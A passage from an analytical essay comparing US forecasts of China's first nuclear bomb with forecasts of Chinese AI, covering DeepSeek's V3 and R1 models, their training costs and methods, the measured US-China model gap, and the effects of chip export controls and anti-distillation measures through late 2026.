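Officials had been preparing the public for a Chinese bomb since September 1962, when Rusk approved a program to influence opinion abroad. It included articles that the CIA would place in foreign newspapers without revealing their source. Robert Johnson advised his superiors to react quietly to the test so that American comment would not exaggerate its importance.

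Rusk's announcement of 29 September 1964 was part of this effort. Whiting had persuaded him to tell the world to expect a test, although the agencies' analysts, in their formal estimate, did not expect one until the following year. Rusk would have looked a little foolish if Whiting had been wrong, but the announcement meant that a test would not seem to catch Washington unprepared.

On the day of the test, President Johnson said that its military significance "should not be over-estimated". *Communist China Explodes Its First Nuclear Device* (Samuelson, 1964) reported that experts expected China to take four to ten years to develop an operational way to deliver a bomb. That estimate was too long. In May 1965 a Chinese bomber dropped the country's second nuclear device, which gave China a very limited ability to strike its neighbors, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1965 CINCPAC China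 Assessment* (2000).

The calm approach mostly worked. Several ambassadors told Rusk that his warning had lessened the shock, and a State Department official found "no panic" in East Asia outside Taiwan. But playing down the test also made it harder to rouse opposition to it, and Rusk was disappointed that other countries did not condemn it more strongly.

### A hundred million dead, and Sentinel

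The Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs was much more pessimistic. On 7 October 1964, nine days before the test, it wrote that China would be able to destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington by 1975. By 1980, it thought, Americans would have to consider "a possible 100 million U.S. deaths" whenever a serious conflict with China threatened.

This forecast assumed that China's nuclear forces would grow quickly, and they did not. By 1974 China had about 130 missiles and bombers able to carry nuclear weapons, none of which could hit those four cities. By 2000 it had about 20 ICBMs. Twenty large warheads could have killed millions of Americans, so Pentagon officials were right that China would one day be able to threaten American cities. But they expected the threat too soon, and they assumed China would choose to build whatever it might be able to build.

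Other analysts had judged Chinese intentions much better. From 1962, researchers at RAND, and then the State Department's intelligence bureau, argued that a nuclear China would stay cautious because it would still be far weaker than the United States. The agencies agreed in July 1963 but added that China's leaders might overestimate their strength and "embark on radical new external courses". Ewing had tried to get this passage removed, complaining that its only purpose was to let the agencies say afterwards that they had given a warning.

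Fear of Chinese missiles helped persuade the United States to plan a missile defense. On 18 September 1967, three months after China's hydrogen bomb test, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a light system, soon named Sentinel, that would cost about $5 billion. He spent much of the speech explaining why a full defense against the Soviet Union would be futile, since the Soviets could build more missiles to overwhelm it. China would have only a few ICBMs for years, and he thought a light defense could stop those.

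China was at least partly a pretext for Sentinel. Congress and the Joint Chiefs wanted a defense against Soviet missiles, and Johnson faced an election the next year. Sentinel let him build a smaller system without committing the country to the much larger one they wanted. But McNamara did not invent the Chinese threat. The State Department had told Rusk in March that China might have ICBMs in 1971. Denney had foreseen that such missiles would lead to calls for missile defenses, though he expected the calls to come from Asia.

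In 1969, President Nixon changed the system's main purpose to protecting American missile silos from a Soviet attack. Its only site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in 1975 and closed within months, about five years before China had an ICBM in service.

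## What was surprising about DeepSeek's 2025 release, and to whom?

The American government has declassified its estimates of the Soviet and Chinese bombs, so historians can compare them with what happened. Most of its pre-2025 estimates of Chinese AI are still secret, so the forecasts that outsiders can check come from executives and researchers who spoke in public. Most of those forecasts put China one to three years behind.

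In June 2023 the researchers Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the gap at possibly two years in April 2024. A month later Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead. That July DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years. In December, before R1 came out, Schmidt said on television that China had caught up remarkably in the past six months.

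The longer forecasts were wrong, according to the best later measurement. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of ability, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Anyone who expected Chinese models to take two years to catch up was too confident, though some forecasters may have been thinking of chips or engineering experience, which the index does not measure.

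### V3 and R1

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released V3 on 26 December 2024. V3 was an ordinary chatbot model that answered without long reasoning. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, made by training V3 further to reason step by step. Both models were open-weight, so anyone could download their parameters.

OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, only four months before DeepSeek released R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for o1, and 71.5 percent on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7 percent for o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (words or word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

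R1 also showed users its reasoning, while o1 showed only the answer. Nine days after the release, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that he suspected this was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention.

### How V3 saved compute

The biggest saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every token. In V3, much of the model is divided into small networks called experts, and each layer that uses them has 256 to choose from. A simple scoring step picks eight of these for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. As a result, the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

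By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. A model that used all 671 billion parameters every time would have needed 18 times as many, though it would probably also have been a better model.

Mixtures of experts are hard to train because the scoring step tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead added an adjustable offset to each expert's score. After every training step, they lowered the offset slightly for overloaded experts and raised it slightly for underused ones.

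Another saving came from compressing V3's attention memory. A model uses all the earlier tokens to choose the next one, and it stores two lists of numbers for each of those tokens, called keys and values, to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation, this store can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 keeps a short compressed version and rebuilds the keys and values from it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running DeepSeek's models on Chinese hardware, reports that this shrinks the store by up to 93.3 percent. The compression mainly makes the model cheaper to run, which matters for a reasoning model because its answers are so long.

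DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, but 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin the training. The engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an unusually large number would reduce precision only within its own group, and regularly moved running totals into 32-bit storage. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

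Finally, the engineers had to deal with slow connections between chips. Sending tokens to experts on other machines took about as long as the calculations, so they rearranged the work to do both at once.

### Rewarding correct answers

DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. DeepSeek gave the model questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and the model wrote 16 solutions to each. Each solution earned one point if its answer was correct and none otherwise, with a separate reward for using the right format.

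The training program then compared each solution with the rest of its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the parameters to make the correct solutions likelier and the wrong ones less likely. A common older method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the scores. Comparing solutions within a group makes that second model unnecessary.

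DeepSeek first tried this on V3 without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the AIME. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it began to correct its own mistakes. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, added a reward for keeping to one language, and later trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning.

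### The $5.6 million figure

The number that alarmed investors was the cost of training V3. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final stages. It assumed that an hour on one H800 chip cost $2 to rent:

$$(2{,}664{,}000 + 119{,}000 + 5{,}000) \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

The hours are plausible. If V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion a second, roughly a third of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which a well-run training job can reach. Outsiders can confirm the size of the model, because DeepSeek published it, but as Amodei points out, they cannot confirm how much text it was trained on.

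The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's paper excludes earlier research and test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of serving users and the further training that produced R1, which DeepSeek later put at only $294,000. It assumes the chips were rented. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion. At that price, buying the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $40 million.

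Bank of America called DeepSeek's training cost figure "misleading" because of what it omitted, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is unfair to DeepSeek, which disclosed the main omissions right after the total. Others misled people by comparing the cost of one training run with the whole budgets of American companies.

### Why Nvidia's shares fell

By the last weekend of January, DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's App Store, and NBC DFW reported that its rise had "roiled" American markets. On Monday, 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI models, fell about 17 percent. The company lost about $590 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. American technology companies together lost about $1 trillion, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

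Investors were apparently worried that if a good model took only 2,048 chips, AI companies would buy far fewer. But demand for chips also depends on how much people use AI. If the same work takes a tenth of the chips, demand halves when people do five times as much of it and doubles when they do 20 times as much. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the "Jevons paradox" as the DeepSeek panic spread.

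Amodei argued more specifically that demand would be high because developers had always used their efficiency gains to train better models, which were worth so much to them. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He had an interest in the argument, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was campaigning for tighter chip controls, but events soon supported him. American companies kept increasing their spending on data centers, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion. In July 2026 another cheap Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, revived doubts about this spending, but analysts still expected demand for compute to rise (Liu 2026, *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*).

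R1 made it less likely that a few American companies could keep charging high prices for the best models. That gave investors a better reason to sell shares in those companies' backers than in the companies' chip supplier.

### Who already knew

The cost figure had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell. On the day V3 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told his many followers that DeepSeek had trained a frontier-grade model on "a joke of a budget". Amodei wrote that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice in December, adding that "we certainly did".

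Specialists had earlier warnings too. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, which already had the mixture of experts and the compressed memory, and priced it so low that larger Chinese companies had to cut their own prices. It published a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024. The V3 report in December named R1 as the source of some of V3's training examples, so its readers knew that a reasoning model was on the way.

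Most people missed the public signs before DeepSeek's release, as they had before Sputnik. In 1957, though, the CIA had warned the president. It is unclear whether anyone gave American leaders a similar warning about DeepSeek. Langan Riekhof and Lin found that the release shocked policymakers, which suggests that any warning had little effect.

Few outsiders knew how OpenAI had trained o1, so even specialists learned from R1 that a fairly simple method could produce similar results within months. In Amodei's view, reasoning training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore catch up until the leaders began spending hundreds of millions.

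### Was the low cost to be expected?

Amodei's main argument was that V3 had cost about what a forecaster should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year. American models of similar quality were roughly a year older. He also judged V3 to be worse than them, by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. If an American model cost $C$, the expected cost of V3 was therefore

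$$\frac{C}{4 \times 2} = \frac{C}{8}$$

Amodei said only that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend implies a cost of about $3.75 million for V3, less than DeepSeek reported. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

Amodei's conclusion depends heavily on the factor of four, which was his guess. In 2020 his own team had estimated that improvements in algorithms alone contributed a factor of about 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 should have cost about $9 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend comfortably. Amodei had good reasons to think the rate had risen since 2020, including better hardware and more efficient ways of using it. Still, his argument shows at most that V3 was not far from the trend.

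He conceded that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost, and he called this geopolitically significant. People who knew the trend could have predicted a model like V3 around the end of 2024, but most would have expected it to be American.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build a competitor. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so outsiders could not judge how much data was involved or whether it went into V3 or R1.

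There was also some public evidence. Soon after V3's release, users found that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. In a later, expanded version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not included such text on purpose. By 2024 the web contained so many of ChatGPT's answers that a model could pick up its habits by accident, so the misidentification does not show whether DeepSeek also collected answers deliberately.

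Distillation is a better explanation for V3's general knowledge than for R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. R1-Zero's jump on the AIME came from training that rewarded correct answers and used no worked solutions. But the starting model also mattered. DeepSeek wrote that V3's training data included a great deal of reasoning, which helped the model produce solutions worth rewarding. Some of that text may have come from OpenAI's models.

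If DeepSeek did copy from OpenAI on a large scale, the $5.6 million understates the full cost even more, because OpenAI had paid for some of the work. But a forecaster would still have been wrong to ignore the possibility of copying. The CIA's analysts made the same mistake in 1949 when they did not account for Soviet spying on the bomb's design.

### How far behind was China afterwards?

In September 2025 the US government published its first detailed comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran R1 and two later DeepSeek models against four American models on 19 sets of tests. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.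 One of the American models cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". That was a fair description of September 2025, though CAISI's findings had a political audience. It is weak evidence that the alarm in January was mistaken, because the American models CAISI tested included GPT-5, which came out more than six months after R1. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that R1 had briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to Business Today (2026).

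CAISI used a better method the next year, when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) treated models like students taking the same exam. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $\delta$, the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

Fitting this formula to the results gives each model a single score, which CAISI scaled so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a typical task were about 12 times as high. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. By then the cost comparison had reversed, and V4 Pro was cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven tests.

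DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind, mainly because DeepSeek had chosen different tests from CAISI's. In CAISI's testing, V4 Pro averaged 96 percent on three mathematics contests and GPT-5.5 averaged 98 percent. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible. Developers cannot easily train a model on private tests, but outsiders cannot check those tests.

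A performance gap can look much smaller in percentages than in months, because scores bunch together near 100 on easy tests. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. Both figures are consistent with a lag of several months.

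A lag measured in months also depends on which American model the analyst measures from. If a Chinese model falls between two American models in capability, and those two were released four months apart, the lag is four months longer when measured from the weaker one. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines, and CAISI also fitted trend lines. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That is half of CAISI's figure, but the two groups used different tests and Epoch was not comparing countries.

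Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test still matters. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, users' votes ranked it above leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly below the newest leading models at cybersecurity tasks, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Also in July, CAISI, the American tester, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but behind the American frontier.

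The newest outlook is less favorable to China. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. That gap would still be much smaller than the two or three years Schmidt described in May 2024.

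## Have chip export controls held Chinese AI back, or made Americans overconfident?

The United States had been restricting sales of AI chips to China for more than two years when DeepSeek released R1. In September 2022, three weeks before the first restrictions, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". Since 2023 the American lead in AI models has averaged about seven months. That could mean the controls failed, or that Chinese companies would have caught up completely without them.

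### The limits, and the chips built to fit under them

The Commerce Department's rule of October 2022 tested two properties of a chip. One was a score for arithmetic, which the department later named total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training models, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The second limit, on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the A100's speed. Exporters needed a license only for chips that reached both limits.

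Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by slowing the connections between chips to 400 gigabytes a second, without reducing their arithmetic performance. The H800 was still legal because of its slower connections, though it scored about 15,800 for arithmetic, more than three times the limit.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped its test of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Exporters now needed a license for any data-center chip with a "total processing performance" score of 4,800 or more, and for some slower chips that packed a lot of computing power into a small area, since a buyer could wire many of those together. A lower tier of restrictions began at 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370.

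The H20 does arithmetic at about 15 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, so it is poor for training, but its memory is faster. For each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and stored data about the earlier tokens from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer. The H20 was therefore good at running reasoning models, which hardly existed when the department wrote the rule. The Trump administration began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

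### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each rule took effect, and some kept buying afterwards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that through 2025, smugglers brought in chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

That range is wide because little is known. Some of the evidence comes from customs records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

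Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The controls covered shipping chips to China, so a developer in Beijing could pay a data center in Malaysia or Thailand to run its training job on newer chips than Nvidia could legally ship to China.

### Which chips did DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, and nobody has produced good evidence against this. The hedge fund it grew out of had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the first export control rule. DeepSeek said in the expanded version of its R1 paper that it had used A100s to prepare experiments on a smaller model. *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment discussion, says DeepSeek acquired most of the chips it trained on when it was legal to sell them to China.

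The rest of DeepSeek's chip supply is in dispute. Amodei described the 50,000 chips it reportedly had as a mix of H800s, H20s and H100s, and thought some had very likely been smuggled. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both statements could be true, since DeepSeek could own H100s that it did not use for the models it has publicly described.

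V3 is weak evidence that export controls cannot work, because DeepSeek trained it on a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. It much more strongly suggests that those limits were badly drawn.

### Do the controls bite later?

The main defense of the controls is that they work slowly. Winter-Levy argued in January 2025 that they did not begin to have a real effect until October 2023, and that American companies were just starting to install the newest chips, so a gap could reopen. In this view, DeepSeek still needed compute despite its efficiency, because more chips let a company run more experiments, generate more training data and serve more users.

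Defenders of the controls also expect the chip shortage to matter more as models grow. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that a leading model might need millions by 2030. A company can quietly collect 25,000 chips through middlemen, but it would be much harder to collect a few million or to hide the power supply they would need.

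DeepSeek's own statements support this. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, the company wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it had been trained with less compute. Liang might have been complaining to attract government help, but the report is harder to dismiss because in it the company admitted a weakness in its own product.

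China also has far less total compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the Chinese companies' share is about 1 million. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings China to about 8 percent.

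Americans therefore have about seven times as much compute, yet their models are only months ahead. A rough calculation shows why this is less odd than it looks. Suppose that leading developers use four times as much compute each year, and that better methods make each unit of compute four times as productive, which was Amodei's guess. Effective compute then grows by a factor $g$ of 16 a year. A country with the same methods but $r$ times less compute is behind by

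$$L = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln 7}{\ln 16} \approx 0.7 \text{ years}$$

or a little over eight months. That is close to the measured lag, though partly by luck, since neither country puts all its chips into one model and Chinese developers can learn from American ones. The result is also sensitive to growth. If American companies stopped increasing their training compute and only methods improved, the same sevenfold shortage would put China about 17 months behind.

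The prediction that the gap would widen has so far been less accurate. Through the autumn of 2026, the gap fluctuated without a steady trend. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026. Both figures are close to the average since 2023, so there is no sign yet that the gap grows with the size of the models.

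Defenders of the controls can reply that Chinese companies were still getting access to restricted chips. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, wrote that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with comparatively limited computing resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, disputes that Moonshot's resources were so limited. He said in July that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, among Nvidia's best chips, and had used others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He published no evidence with the accusation, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot built K3 with the help of American chips, so the model is little evidence of what a Chinese company could do without them.

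### Did the shortage make Chinese companies better?

The opposite view is that the controls pushed Chinese companies to get by with less computing power and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Sheehan thinks DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a side effect of the controls, because Chinese companies had to be creative with what they had. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and had a commercial interest in selling chips to China, said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

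The chip shortage probably pushed DeepSeek towards some of its methods, especially those for coping with slow connections between chips. But American developers were cutting their costs quickly too, and every company has a reason to train a model for less. DeepSeek also published its methods. If companies in both countries adopt a technique that doubles what a chip can do, the country with seven times as many chips still has seven times as much computing power. More efficient methods help China gain on the United States only where Chinese companies keep them secret, or where extra compute has stopped being useful.

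Chinese companies are still making their models more efficient. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models with two to three trillion. Z.ai had planned a model of about three trillion parameters for that month but had not finished it.

The 2022 export rule was meant to stop Chinese factories from making advanced processors. Washington had a small surprise in August 2023, when Huawei began selling a phone whose processor, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC at the 7-nanometer level, was about two generations beyond the rule's limit. SMIC used older machines and exposed each layer several times to draw finer lines than one exposure allows, which is slow and spoils more chips. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, told Congress that there was no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

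Three years later that still seems broadly right for AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, because Nvidia keeps growing. Huawei's large data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

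Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures.

Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, rejected this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The production figures support McGuire, but they do not show that the Chinese effort will fail. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, though mainly because Nvidia's legal sales paused. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI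 Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

The export controls gave China's effort to develop its own chips more customers and urgency, but they did not start it. China announced a national chip plan in 2014, with an initial $26.1 billion, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*.

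### Selling the H200

The administration tested Huang's argument in 2026 by allowing sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100 whose performance score is more than three times the 2023 export limit. It announced the change in December 2025, and from January exporters could apply for case-by-case approval. The government collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the United States. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argued against loosening the controls.

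Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held them up. In July the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first significant deliveries came in August under Chinese import licenses. American licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

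Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That number seems inconsistent with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each, and there had been few sales before that quarter.

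Beijing turned away chips that Chinese companies wanted, to make them less dependent on American technology. This makes it less likely that selling more chips would keep China dependent on Nvidia. It may also be a lasting drawback of the controls, since Chinese officials now know that Washington can cut off the supply. It also makes it harder to estimate how far American policy has held China back, because Chinese policy caused part of the shortage in 2026.

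### The license rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved against rented chips. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so

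$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have been nearly three times over the limit. With newer chips, a few hundred are enough to reach it.

Data centers that already had large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries.

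The threshold applies to one data center or to several that share work as a unit, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected places. Those chips could answer users' questions but would be poorly suited to training a large model, which requires chips to exchange data constantly. If the rule works as written, it should restrict training more than it restricts serving users.

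Its first effects came quickly. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people familiar with the company who said it expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas compute. These sources are anonymous and describe a worst case.

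Congress may write stricter chip controls into law. In early December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted in the annual defense bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The administration already forbids those sales, so the bill would mainly prevent it from reversing that policy. As of 5 December, the bill had not passed.

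### The crackdown on distillation

American companies have tried to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' answers. A company can hide its model's full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, and close accounts that send suspicious questions in bulk. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable and of switching between methods of access to avoid detection.

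The defenses against distillation seem to be having some effect. One of The Business Times' sources said better safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai's three-trillion-parameter model, GLM-5.5, was late. The company had hoped to release it by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could push it into 2027.

Distillation and chips are partial substitutes, since a developer that copies another model's good answers can skip some of the compute-intensive trial and error that produced them. Blocking both should therefore hurt Chinese developers more than blocking either alone. The overlap will also make it hard to tell how much the chip controls contributed if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027.

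### A delay or a barrier?

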